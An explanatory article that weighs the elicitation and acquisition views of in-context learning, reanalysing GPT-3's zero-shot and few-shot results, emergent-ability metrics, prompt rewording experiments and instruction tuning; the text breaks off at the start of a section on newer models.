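# Does the growing few-shot advantage of larger language models count against the elicitation view of in-context learning?

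## What do the elicitation view and the acquisition view claim?

A language model is a program that continues text. It computes how probable each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) is, given the text so far, and by adding one token after another it can produce an answer, a story or a translation. It gets this ability from training, in which an automatic procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model's parameters or weights, until its predictions fit a large body of text. Researchers measure a model's size by its number of parameters. Users steer a trained model through a prompt, the text they give it to continue.

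Including a few solved examples in the prompt often improves a language model's answers, and in 2020 OpenAI researchers reported that the improvement was often greater in larger models. There are two competing explanations for this pattern. On the acquisition view, the ability to learn new tasks from examples appeared, or grew greatly, as models got bigger. On the elicitation view, the examples mainly bring out abilities the model already learned in training, and larger models have more of these abilities.

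### Prompts with and without demonstrations

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained eight models of the same general design, ranging from 125 million parameters to 175 billion for the largest, GPT-3. GPT-2, OpenAI's previous model, had 1.5 billion. All eight were base models, trained only to predict text and not tuned afterwards to follow instructions.

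The team tested the models under three conditions, which differ in the number of demonstrations (solved examples) in the prompt. Zero-shot prompting uses only a description of the task, one-shot prompting adds one demonstration, and few-shot prompting adds several. In the GPT-3 tests, few-shot prompts typically had between 10 and 100 demonstrations, limited by the 2,048 tokens that the model could process at once.

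Brown and colleagues illustrated the conditions with English-to-French translation. The last two word pairs in the table come from a similar prompt in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024). A slash marks a new line.

| Condition | Text that the model has to continue |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Translate English to French: / cheese => |
| One-shot | Translate English to French: / sea otter => loutre de mer / cheese => |
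| Few-shot, three demonstrations | Translate English to French: / sea otter => loutre de mer / hello => bonjour / thank you => merci / cheese => |

The correct continuation is "fromage" each time. The model's weights do not change, so the demonstrations affect only how it processes this prompt, and that effect does not carry over to the next one.

This is usually called in-context learning, a term people use in two ways. In the broad sense, a model does a task better because of what the prompt contains, with its weights fixed. Lampinen and colleagues count any context that nontrivially improves later predictions, even instructions. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, notes that many practitioners use the term more narrowly, for cases in which the model appears to learn a new task from the prompt. The narrow sense settles the disputed question by definition, so the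 broad sense is the safer choice.

The dispute centres on the few-shot advantage, a model's few-shot score minus its zero-shot score on the same task. Brown and colleagues found that scores rose fairly smoothly with model size in the zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot conditions, while the gap between the conditions "often grows with model capacity". They said this perhaps meant that larger models were "more proficient meta-learners".

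### Who holds which view

Some early readers saw GPT-3 as something new. Stanford HAI's *The AI Index 2021 Report* (2021) described its success at tasks it had not been explicitly trained on as "surprising behavior" that was "mostly absent in the much smaller GPT-2". *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) called in-context learning an emergent property that was "neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise".

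These remarks support the acquisition view less strongly than they may seem to, because they cover prompts that contain only an instruction as well as prompts with demonstrations. GPT-2 could fail with either kind because it was bad at the tasks themselves, regardless of how well it could learn from examples. It also did not always fail. Brown and colleagues cite a score of 55 for the earlier prompting method on CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation. GPT-3 raised this substantially, to 81.5, without demonstrations.

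Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguished applying a task already familiar from training from learning a new link between inputs and labels. They concluded from experiments on three families of models that models acquire the ability to learn new links as they scale. This is a more exact, testable version of the acquisition view, and it does not rest only on the size of the few-shot advantage.

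The best-known statement of the elicitation view is *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021). Reynolds and McDonell objected to the idea, implied by the title of the GPT-3 paper, that the model was learning its tasks from the demonstrations. They argued that demonstrations often help instead with "task location in the model's existing space of learned tasks", meaning that they point the model to a task it can already do. They focused on translation. Three word pairs, or even sixty-four sentence pairs, are far too few to teach French, so the vocabulary and grammar must already be in the weights, and the demonstrations can only direct the model to use them. Their main evidence was a reworded zero-shot prompt that matched or beat few-shot prompting on one translation test.

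The elicitation view also appears in recent surveys. In *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a few relevant examples serve to "prime the LLM to select the right background knowledge". Lampinen and colleagues do not commit themselves to the elicitation view, but they report that listing problems in the prompt without their solutions can raise scores substantially. This fits the view well, because the list contains no answers to learn from. They suggest that for common tasks such as school mathematics the list may cue the relevant skill, and that answers would be strictly necessary only for truly novel tasks. They leave room for another explanation, in which training has narrowed down the plausible tasks so far that unsolved problems are enough even for an unseen task.

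Brown and colleagues took neither side. They used "meta-learning" for the combination of an outer loop, training over a vast range of text, and an inner loop, adaptation within a single prompt. They reserved "in-context learning" for the inner loop. In a footnote they wrote that these terms were "intended to remain agnostic" on whether the model learns new tasks from scratch or recognises patterns from its training. Their claim elsewhere that larger models are better at in-context learning therefore fits either view.

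They returned to the question when discussing the limitations of their work, and described a spectrum. At one end, the model has seen examples in training of exactly the kind that the test contains. Further along, it recognises a familiar task in an unfamiliar format, or adapts to a particular style of a general task such as question answering. At the far end, it learns a skill from scratch. They thought GPT-3's place on this spectrum might vary from task to task. Translation "clearly must be learned during pretraining" (the training on text that comes before any prompt), whereas unscrambling words or using invented ones seemed especially likely to be learned from the prompt. They did not test this, but if they are right, a single verdict on "few-shot learning", averaged over dozens of tasks, could mislead.

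Later work has often taken a position between the two views. de Wynter (2026), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, argues that in-context learning counts as learning in the mathematical sense, even though models rely on prior knowledge and the demonstrations they are given. Niu et al. (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, describe it as more than memorisation of the training text but less than an independent symbolic algorithm. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, built prompts in which copying a nearby demonstration gives one answer and combining information from the whole prompt gives another. About a third of their 17 models preferred the copied answer, a few showed no clear preference, and the rest preferred the combined answer. A model can therefore respond strongly to demonstrations without having worked out what they have in common, and we can't tell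 from a higher score alone whether it has.

### Skill, location and learning

Much of the disagreement comes from treating "getting better with examples" as one ability. At least three things can grow with model size.

Task skill is how well a model performs once it is clear which task the user wants. For the prompt in the table, task skill is how good the model's French is.

Task location is working out from the prompt which already learned task the user wants. A model with excellent French can still fail at this. Given only "cheese =>", it might produce a description of cheese or another English word, because many documents continue that way. Reynolds and McDonell saw such failures in their tests, where the output was sometimes another French sentence or a row of blanks instead of a translation.

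In task learning, the model uses the demonstrations to learn a rule it did not already have. Suppose a user sorts words into "foo" and "bar" by a rule they have just made up. No training text contains the rule, so a model that continues the list correctly has either learned it from the demonstrations or guessed correctly.

Other researchers draw similar distinctions, though their terms do not match perfectly. Pan and colleagues use "task recognition" to cover both recognising the task and applying what training taught about it, so a recognition score mixes location with skill. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025), a mainly theoretical paper with tests on numerical tasks, distinguishes between selecting the right task from the context and generalising well to tasks and sequences absent from training. It reports that training data with heavier tails, meaning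 more rare and extreme cases, improves task selection but harms generalisation when training data is limited. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, likewise report that recognition and learning compete during training. Skill, location and learning therefore may not rise together as a model grows, and one total score cannot show which of them rose.

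Both sides agree that task skill grew with model size. On the elicitation view, the growing few-shot advantage can be explained by improvements in both skill and task location. For example, a larger model is better at French and better at telling from three word pairs that French is wanted. On the acquisition view, task learning must also have grown, and its growth must account for a good part of the advantage.

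Both views accept that the weights stay fixed during in-context learning. If a large model can infer a made-up sorting rule from ten examples, training must have put that capacity for inference in its weights, and in a sense the demonstrations "elicit" it. But if this counts as elicitation, the elicitation view would be true of every possible result. To have any content, the view must claim that the model could already do the particular task and that the demonstrations brought out that ability. A general capacity for learning unfamiliar tasks belongs to the acquisition view, even though it also comes from training.

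### A strong claim and a weak one

The elicitation view has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, small models have the same ability as large ones and only lack the right prompt, so a good enough prompt should bring a small model up to the level of a large one. In the weak version, demonstrations reveal what a model already has, whatever its size. A small model may have much less to reveal, and may also be worse at locating the task.

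It is hard to find anyone who defends the strong claim, and Reynolds and McDonell do not. They write that models before GPT-3 had "much less capability to understand abstract descriptions of tasks", and they call specifying a task by demonstration "a possibility opened by GPT-3". Their explanation is that ordinary text often repeats instances of one pattern, and that GPT-3, unlike earlier models, had learned this regularity robustly enough to apply it to bare lists of examples. On their account, models did get better with scale at using demonstrations, specifically at using them to locate a task they had already learned.

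### The argument under test

The argument against the elicitation view is that demonstrations help large models more than small ones. If demonstrations only brought out abilities the models already had, they should help about equally at every size. So something beyond elicitation must be growing with model size, and the natural candidate is the ability to learn from examples.

If that is right, scale had produced a kind of ability that smaller models' scores gave little reason to expect, and GPT-3 was a break in the trend of AI progress. If skill and location account for the growth, GPT-3 looks more like another step in an existing trend that few-shot prompts made easier to see.

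The argument is a serious objection to the strong claim if demonstrations are a fair way to prompt a small model to do the task. If small models had the full ability and needed only a clear prompt, solved examples should have provided one, and the small models should have caught up with the larger ones.

The weak claim is harder to refute, because it concerns one model at a time and the argument compares models. To count against it, the argument needs its middle step, that bringing out existing abilities helps models of every size about equally. That step is doubtful even for people. Telling someone that the answer should be in French helps them little if they know ten words of the language and a great deal if they are fluent, but it doesn't teach them any French in either case.

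## How much did the few-shot advantage grow in GPT-3?

The claim that demonstrations help larger models more comes mainly from the GPT-3 tests of 2020. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, with 125 million, 350 million, 760 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6.7 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens from the same mixture of filtered web pages, books and Wikipedia. Less training data therefore does not explain why the smaller models did worse. But training them took far less computation, since each token takes more computation to process in a bigger model, so "size" in these results means parameters and computation together.

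Up to 13 billion parameters, each GPT-3 model is between 1.7 and 2.8 times as big as the one before it, but the largest is more than thirteen times as big as the second largest. If a score climbs steadily within that gap, the data show only a single large rise.

The few-shot prompts contained 20 demonstrations for choosing the ending of a story, 50 for arithmetic and 64 for factual questions. On multiple-choice tests, the team compared the probabilities the model assigned to the options. On the other tests, the team scored the model's written answers against a reference.

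### The average and the tasks behind it

The paper's summary chart averages 42 benchmarks scored by accuracy. According to its caption, few-shot scores rise faster than zero-shot scores, "demonstrating that larger models are more proficient at in-context learning". In the introduction, Brown and colleagues write "perhaps" where the caption has "demonstrating", and they warn that the chart is not "a rigorous or meaningful benchmark in itself".

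The warning is justified. The full results contain exactly 42 benchmarks scored by accuracy or exact match, presumably the ones behind the chart. Averaging them again gives a few-shot advantage of 1.9 points at 125 million parameters, 9.3 at 13 billion and 14.7 at 175 billion. But the team created 15 of the 42 tasks, ten in arithmetic and five in unscrambling words. Those 15 account for about two-thirds of the growth across the whole range and about four-fifths of the growth between 13 billion and 175 billion. On the other 27 benchmarks, the average advantage still grows, from 2.7 points to 7.6 and then to 9.1, but most of that growth comes by 13 billion parameters.

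Individual tasks differ even more. The table shows the few-shot advantage in percentage points, calculated from the results Brown and colleagues published for every task and model size.

| Task | 125M | 350M | 760M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 1.1 | 2.7 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 7.2 | 11.2 | 13.2 | 15.3 |
| TriviaQA | 2.8 | 8.7 | 12.5 | 12.4 | 11.0 | 12.9 | 15.7 | 6.9 |
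| Two-digit addition | 1.3 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 7.8 | 9.4 | 40.1 | 23.1 |
| HellaSwag | −0.2 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| LAMBADA | −20.7 | −13.9 | 2.8 | −6.6 | 11.0 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 10.2 |
| SuperGLUE average | 9.6 | 8.8 | 10.0 | 10.4 | 14.2 | 11.3 | 12.5 | 15.0 |

Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that the model has to answer from memory, fits the standard account best, because the few-shot advantage grows with each increase in model size. Brown and colleagues suggest that the large gain from demonstrations on this task may reflect a mismatch between the questions and the model's training text. If so, the demonstrations partly serve to show the model what sort of answer is wanted.

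TriviaQA also tests factual knowledge. The few-shot advantage on it grows up to 13 billion parameters, then falls by more than half in the largest model. Between those two models, the zero-shot score rose from 41.8 to 64.3, which left less for demonstrations to add, so the largest model was not obviously worse at using them. The advantage on two-digit addition also peaks at 13 billion parameters and then falls.

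On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible ending to a story or a set of instructions, the few-shot advantage is negligible at every size, although accuracy rises from 34% to 79% as the models get larger. A base model continues text sensibly anyway, so the demonstrations probably had little to clarify.

On LAMBADA, where the task is to supply the last word of a passage, demonstrations lowered the accuracy of the small models. Without demonstrations, models continue the text and can be marked wrong for a natural phrase that is longer than one word. The few-shot prompts present the task as filling in a blank, so that models can infer from the examples that the answer is exactly one word. With this format, the smallest model's accuracy fell from 42.7% to 22.0%, while the largest model's rose from 76.2% to 86.4%. Every model did worse with one demonstration than with none, which Brown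 and colleagues attribute to the models needing several examples to recognise the pattern. The two conditions differ in format as well as in the presence of examples, so the small models may have done worse partly because the format was unfamiliar.

SuperGLUE averages scores on eight tests of language understanding, and one of them, WiC, distorts the average few-shot advantage. In WiC, the model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Guessing would give about 50%, yet every model scored exactly 0.00 zero-shot, which points to a fault in the prompt or the scoring. With demonstrations, the models scored around 50%, no better than guessing, but this added six or seven points to the average advantage at every size. Without WiC, the advantage grows from 3.7 points at 125 million parameters to 9.2 at 175 billion. The published average therefore overstates the absolute advantage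 and understates its relative growth.

Translation into English is an exception to the general trend, because demonstrations helped some small models more than the largest one. BLEU, the usual metric, scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how closely its wording overlaps with a human translation. From French to English, the 350-million-parameter model scored 2.5 with only a request to translate and 25.5 with 64 example pairs, which is higher than the 175-billion model's zero-shot score of 21.2. The few-shot advantage was 23 points at 350 million parameters, 28 at 1.3 billion, and 18 at 175 billion. By Reynolds and McDonell's argument about translation, the small model must already have known a fair amount of French and failed to use it when it was merely asked.

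### The variance objection

The blogger Nostalgebraist, who had worked extensively with GPT-2, objected to the average within days of the paper's release, in a post called *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*. In the discussion below it, the blogger accepted that growth was slow and steady on average but thought the average hid great variance between tasks. The trend was encouraging on some tasks, including several translation and commonsense tests, but not on a large share of the others. Training loss (the error in predicting the next token), by contrast, had fallen smoothly and predictably all the way to 175 billion parameters.

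The post also objected that extra demonstrations seemed to matter little. On SuperGLUE, one demonstration beat none, but the line was "pretty flat" after that. Brown and colleagues describe the same scores as steadily improving with the number of examples. The scores fit either description. The 175-billion-parameter model scored 58.2 with no demonstrations, 68.9 with one and 73.2 with 32, so the first example added 10.7 points and the next 31 added 4.3. More than half of that first gain came from WiC rising from an impossible score of zero to chance level. Without the WiC gain, the first example and the other 31 contributed about equally.

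A commenter called dxu answered that a flat curve does not prove much. On several tasks the smaller models' curves had been flat too, until an apparent "phase change" in the largest model, so a task on which GPT-3 still did badly might just need a bigger one. Dxu took the variance across tasks as evidence of general ability, since GPT-3 could do many tasks that smaller models could not. Nostalgebraist read the graphs differently and thought further argument about them unproductive, but explained the position behind that reading, which is that language models know all sorts of things even at small scale and know them "less noisily" as they grow. That position is close to the elicitation view.

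The data on the few-shot advantage support the objection. Among the 27 benchmarks that are neither arithmetic nor word puzzles, ten show an advantage of less than two points at 175 billion parameters, and on three of those ten the demonstrations lowered the score. The commenter's point holds up better for absolute scores. On two tests of whether one sentence follows from another, few-shot scores do seem to rise mainly at the largest size. On RTE, which has two possible answers, the few-shot score was 60.6% at 13 billion parameters and 72.9% at 175 billion. On the third and hardest round of ANLI, which has three possible answers, the smaller models scored around chance and the largest scored 40.2%. But a sudden rise in the few-shot score doesn't show how the advantage changed without the zero-shot score for comparison, and on RTE the advantage at 175 billion is a moderate 9.4 points.

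### Percentage points and log-odds

So far the advantage has been a difference in percentage points. This choice affects the answer, because the same number of points can mean different things depending on the starting accuracy. Going from 1% to 2% doubles the number of right answers, while going from 50% to 51% raises it by only 2%. A common alternative is to convert each accuracy p into log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), and subtract those instead. The odds are the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, so a difference of 1 in log-odds means that demonstrations multiplied this ratio by about 2.7.

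Brown and colleagues published only ordinary scores. The log-odds below are a recalculation from those scores and do not appear in their paper.

| Task and model | Zero-shot odds | Few-shot odds | Log-odds, zero-shot | Log-odds, few-shot | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, 125M | 0.0064/0.9936 = 0.0064 | 0.0172/0.9828 = 0.0175 | −5.045 | −4.045 | 1.00 |
| Natural Questions, 175B | 0.146/0.854 = 0.171 | 0.299/0.701 = 0.427 | −1.766 | −0.852 | 0.91 |
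| SuperGLUE, 125M | 0.406/0.594 = 0.684 | 0.502/0.498 = 1.008 | −0.381 | 0.008 | 0.39 |
| SuperGLUE, 175B | 0.582/0.418 = 1.392 | 0.732/0.268 = 2.731 | 0.331 | 1.005 | 0.67 |

On Natural Questions, the few-shot advantage grows fourteenfold in percentage points but not at all in log-odds. At the sizes between the smallest and largest models, the log-odds advantage lies between 0.85 and 1.20 with no trend, so demonstrations multiplied the odds of a right answer by roughly two and a half to three at nearly every size. On the SuperGLUE average, the advantage still grows in log-odds, though the average mixes accuracy with other scores, so its odds are only a rough approximation. Without WiC, the advantage grows from 0.15 to 0.45.

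The few-shot advantage grows on some other tasks and shrinks on others. On TriviaQA it falls from 0.55 in log-odds at 125 million parameters to 0.32 at 175 billion. On two-digit subtraction it is almost the same in percentage points at 13 billion and 175 billion (39.8 and 40.9), but in log-odds it roughly doubles, from 2.0 to 4.2. On two-digit addition it falls from 40.1 to 23.1 points between the same two models but rises in log-odds. The log-odds advantage is 1.9 at 13 billion. At 175 billion it is undefined, because the few-shot score was 100% and computing the odds would require dividing by zero. But a model that makes no mistakes on the test's 2,000 problems very probably has a true error rate below 0.15%, and even at that rate the advantage would be about 5.3.

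Neither scale is right in general. Someone who wants to use the model cares about points, since 15 more right answers in every 100 questions are worth much more than one more. Log-odds are more natural for someone who thinks of a model as having a level of ability and each question as having a level of difficulty, which is how designers of school exams often treat their data. The elicitation and acquisition views do not specify a scale, but the argument from the growing advantage needs one, because "demonstrations should help about equally at every size" is a definite prediction only once a scale is chosen.

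Some comparisons hold on any scale that keeps higher scores higher. If demonstrations lower one model's score and raise another's, as on LAMBADA, no such scale can make the two effects equal. The same is true when one model's whole range from zero-shot to few-shot lies inside another's. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about a passage, the 13-billion model went from 66.2% to 70.2% and the 175-billion model from 60.5% to 77.5%, so the larger model gained more on every scale, though partly because its zero-shot score was lower. On Natural Questions, the smallest and largest models' ranges do not overlap, so a suitable scale could make either model's few-shot advantage the larger one. The same holds for the published SuperGLUE average. The pattern in the summary chart is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, even before considering its cause.

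### Arithmetic, and whether the curves jump

The arithmetic tests showed the sharpest gains in the paper. Each of the ten tests had 2,000 randomly generated problems, and only exact answers counted. On two-digit addition with 50 demonstrations, the eight models scored, from smallest to largest, 2.0%, 4.1%, 3.5%, 4.5%, 8.9%, 11.9%, 55.5% and 100%. On three-digit addition, no model below 13 billion parameters reached 1%, the 13-billion model scored 8.4%, and the 175-billion model scored 80.4%. Brown and colleagues call the change from the second-largest model to the largest "a significant jump", although they describe most of their results as scaling smoothly.

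*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* also checks whether GPT-3 had memorised the sums. A search of the training data found 17 matches for the 2,000 three-digit additions and only two for the subtractions. Wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests the model was attempting the calculation.

The demonstrations' contribution is less clear. Nostalgebraist argued that arithmetic was a bad test of few-shot learning. If a model has learned ordinary addition from its training text, it does not need 50 examples to know what "plus" means. If it instead works out from the examples what the symbols mean, it has a general ability to reason about unfamiliar formal systems, which would be remarkable in a language model and should have been the paper's main claim. The blogger doubted that the team meant this, and proposed testing models on made-up arithmetic to find out whether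 they had this ability.

The one-shot results support the sceptical reading, at least for easy sums. On two-digit addition, the 13-billion model scored 15.4% with no demonstrations, 73.0% with one and only 55.5% with fifty. The 2.7-billion and 6.7-billion models also did better with one than with fifty. Nobody could infer the rules of addition from a single sum, so that one example must have conveyed something simpler, such as that a number should come next. Harder problems are a partial exception. Between one demonstration and fifty, the largest model rose from 65.5% to 80.4% on three-digit addition and from 78.7% to 94.2% on three-digit subtraction, though we cannot tell from the scores alone how the extra examples helped. Brown and colleagues were also cautious, writing that the results suggested adaptation to the task or "at the very least recognition of the task".

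The jump may depend on how the answers are scored. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many sudden leaps in ability come from the researcher's choice of metric. Suppose an answer has five tokens and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is correct is p⁵. If p rises steadily through 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the exact-match score goes through 3%, 8%, 17%, 33% and 59%. The exact-match score appears to jump even though the model's accuracy on each token improves steadily.

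"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tests models from the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. As the models got larger, exact-match scores stayed near zero and then rose sharply. Improvement was gradual when measured by how many tokens would have to change to correct the model's answer. With more test problems, small differences from zero became detectable, and the smaller models proved to do better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, more than 92% of the abilities reported to emerge suddenly did so under one of two metrics, exact match or a multiple-choice grade that gives no partial credit.

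A rough version of the same correction works for the three-digit addition scores from the GPT-3 paper. If all three digits of an answer must be right and errors are independent, the cube root of the score estimates the accuracy per digit. The few-shot scores of 0.9%, 8.4% and 80.4% at 6.7 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters become 21%, 44% and 93%. The independence assumption is crude, since a forgotten carry affects the next digit, but the calculation shows that much of the sharp rise comes from giving no credit for partly correct answers. Some of it remains after the correction. The estimates for the models from 1.3 billion to 6.7 billion parameters are 18%, 20% and 21%, so the curve is still almost flat before it begins to climb.

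Jason Wei, who helped popularise the idea of emergent abilities, replied in a 2023 blog post that exact match is often what we care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, he argued, and giving partial credit for 37 is itself arbitrary. This is a fair defence of the metric, but it doesn't settle whether something abrupt happens inside the model, which is what Schaeffer and colleagues were asking.

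Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) replied in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* by comparing models by training loss instead of size. They found that on certain tasks performance stays at the level of guessing until the loss falls below a threshold, and then improves. This held for continuous metrics as well as all-or-nothing ones. If they are right, the choice of metric explains some jumps but not others. A threshold in loss is still compatible with gradual change in the model, because a task may need several skills that improve at different rates.

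Two-digit addition seems to be one of the cases that a change of metric doesn't fully explain. In log-odds, the few-shot score rises by 0.3 between 2.7 billion and 6.7 billion parameters and by 2.2 between 6.7 billion and 13 billion, though both steps roughly double the model's size. The uneven spacing of the models can't explain the larger rise either, since it comes before the thirteenfold gap between 13 billion and 175 billion.

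Most of the other curves are gradual. Few-shot scores on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HellaSwag rise with every increase in size, and scores on LAMBADA and several SuperGLUE tasks fluctuate but don't jump dramatically at the largest size. Zero-shot translation is an exception, which Brown and colleagues don't mention when they report a smooth trend across all language pairs and all three conditions. From French to English, the zero-shot score was 3.1 at 1.3 billion parameters, 20.6 at 2.7 billion and 15.1 at 6.7 billion, while the few-shot scores were 31.1, 33.7 and 34.9. The models' French was improving slowly while their response to a request without examples changed abruptly.

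Arithmetic scores jumped both with and without demonstrations. The zero-shot score on two-digit addition rose from 15.4% to 76.9% between the two largest models, and on both addition and subtraction the 175-billion-parameter model did better with no demonstrations than any smaller model did with fifty. So the most striking improvement in the GPT-3 results is mostly an improvement in the model's ability to add, and it would have been visible without worked examples in the prompt.

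## Would a clearer request have closed the gap?

A few-shot advantage can be large because the demonstrations work well or because the zero-shot prompt works badly, and the WiC prompt was an extreme case of a bad one. If many of the original zero-shot prompts were unclear, part of the advantage reported in 2020 came from their wording, and clearer zero-shot prompts should shrink it. Reynolds and McDonell tested this in 2021 on translation from French to English.

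### The translation experiment

They scored the translations with BLEU, which counts matching word sequences. Let p₁ be the share of single words in the model's output that also appear in a human translation of the same text, and let p₂, p₃ and p₄ be the same share for sequences of two, three and four words. Then

BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

B is a penalty for brevity. It equals 1 when the output is at least as long as the human translation and falls as the output gets shorter, so a model can't score well by writing only a few words that are likely to match. Even good translations score far below 100, because there are many ways to translate a sentence.

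BLEU pools its counts over the whole test set, so a weak translator and a good one that often misunderstands the request can get the same score. Suppose a model would score 35 if it translated every sentence, but 40% of the time it writes another French sentence of similar length instead. Hardly any of that French matches the English reference, so each of the four shares falls to about 60% of its former value, and BLEU falls to about 21. The zero-shot failures Reynolds and McDonell saw with OpenAI's original prompt were often of this kind.

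They traced such failures to ambiguity in the prompt. More French is a reasonable continuation of "Translate French to English:" and a French sentence, since the passage may be longer than one sentence. So they looked for prompts that only a translation could sensibly continue. Their "simple colon" prompt puts the French sentence after "French:" and ends with "English:" on a new line, and it does not use the word "translate". Their "master translator" prompt gives the French phrase and then continues, "The masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English:".

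They ran these prompts on Babbage and Curie, two models OpenAI sold access to, and took them to be the versions of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The table compares their results with the SacreBLEU scores from the GPT-3 paper. Brown and colleagues also reported another version of BLEU for each translation test, and its scores are slightly lower.

| Prompt | Demonstrations | Babbage (or 6.7B) | Curie (or 13B) |
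|---|---|---|---|
| Original, published scores | 0 | 15.5 | 22.4 |
| Original, published scores | 1 | 31.6 | 31.4 |
| Original, published scores | 64 | 36.4 | 38.3 |
| Original, rerun | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| Original, rerun | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| Original, rerun | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Simple colon | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Simple colon | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Simple colon | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Master translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

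In the published scores, the few-shot advantage is 20.9 points for the smaller model and 15.9 for the larger. In the rerun, which used ten demonstrations instead of 64, it is 9.2 points for both. With the simple colon prompt, the advantage almost disappears, at 0.6 points for the smaller model (Babbage) and 0.1 for the larger (Curie).

A single demonstration in the colon format lowered both models' scores by more than five points. Reynolds and McDonell read the outputs and found that the models had treated the example as part of one continuing story, so its content appeared in the next translation. With ten demonstrations the scores recovered, presumably because ten unrelated sentences don't read like one story.

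Switching from the original request to the simple colon also raised the zero-shot score of Curie, the larger model, by 14.6 points and Babbage's by only 7.6, which widened the gap between them from 2.8 points to 9.8. Because the new wording gave the models no examples to learn from, this result contradicts the assumption that elicitation helps models of every size about equally.

### How far the result goes

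Reynolds and McDonell tested only one language pair in one direction, for lack of time and money. They report that simple format changes also improved most of the worst zero-shot prompts in the GPT-3 paper, especially for question answering, but they give no scores for those. They also give no scores for the 175-billion-parameter model, whose few-shot advantage attracted the most attention.

Their rerun did not match the published results either. With one demonstration, Babbage scored 21.8 where the paper reported 31.6, a difference they attributed to changes in OpenAI's service or to unknown settings. Limits on the service also kept them from running 64 demonstrations, so we don't know what 64 demonstrations in the colon format would have scored. Their best zero-shot scores, 26.5 and 33.3, are still below the published 64-shot scores of 36.4 and 38.3. By that comparison, clearer wording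 closed about half of the gap for the smaller model and about two-thirds for the larger.

The model sizes were guesses, and probably wrong. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open language models, ran OpenAI's commercial models on four standard tests and compared the results with those in the GPT-3 paper. On HellaSwag, Babbage scored 54.5%, against 54.7% for the 1.3-billion-parameter model and 67.4% for the 6.7-billion one. Curie's scores came closest to those of the 6.7-billion model. If these estimates are right, Babbage and Curie should be compared with smaller models, which makes the zero-shot prompts look better. Curie's 33.3 is then about three points below the published 64-shot score instead of five, and Babbage's 26.5 is about five points below instead of ten.

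Babbage's score of 15.9 with the original prompt suggests instead that its size is nearer 6.7 billion parameters, where Brown and colleagues reported 15.5, than 1.3 billion, where they reported roughly 3. But their zero-shot scores change too erratically with size to be a good guide.

Reynolds and McDonell also proposed, but did not run, a cleaner test that would separately score the cases in which the model at least attempted the task. If demonstrations mainly help the model locate the task, its zero-shot and 64-shot scores on those cases should be nearly equal.

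### Training models to follow requests

Instruction tuning addresses the same problem by training the model to understand ordinary requests. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) made a model called FLAN by further training a base model of 137 billion parameters on 62 existing datasets, each rewritten as instructions in ten different wordings. To test it on kinds of task it had not practised, they sorted the datasets into twelve clusters and left the cluster they were testing on out of the tuning. The version tested on inference, for example, had seen no inference problems during tuning.

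Zero-shot FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, although GPT-3 was the larger model. It also beat few-shot GPT-3 on ten datasets. Comparing FLAN with its own base model is fairer, since GPT-3 had different training data. On sentiment analysis, paraphrase detection and several other tasks, zero-shot FLAN generally matched or beat the few-shot base model. On translation, few-shot GPT-3 still beat zero-shot FLAN in most cases.

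Tuning helped least on tasks that already consisted of continuing text. On seven tests of commonsense and pronoun resolution, most of which ask the model to finish a sentence or passage, FLAN beat the untuned model on only three. This fits the GPT-3 results on HellaSwag.

The gains depended heavily on model size. Wei and colleagues tuned models of 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters and tested them zero-shot on tasks left out of the tuning. The two largest improved substantially. The models with 8 billion parameters or fewer did worse than before tuning, perhaps because learning some forty tuning tasks had used up their capacity. This counts against the strong version of the elicitation view, in which small models lack only a clear request, but is consistent with the weak one. It is also another case of larger models gaining more without any demonstrations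 in the prompt.

In 2021, instruction tuning shrank the advantage of demonstrations for FLAN but did not remove it. When Wei and colleagues added up to 16 demonstrations, scores rose on every cluster of tasks, most clearly on translation, factual questions and turning structured data into prose. Answers to these tasks can take many forms, and the researchers suggest that the examples helped the model understand the format. Demonstrations also made the score depend less on the wording of the instruction.

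### Zero-shot and few-shot scores in newer models

Since then the advantage has shrunk further on many tasks, and in some strong models it has turned negative. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested instruction-tuned models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on school and competition mathematics. Their demonstrations were chains of thought, which are worked solutions that show each step, and every prompt told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box.

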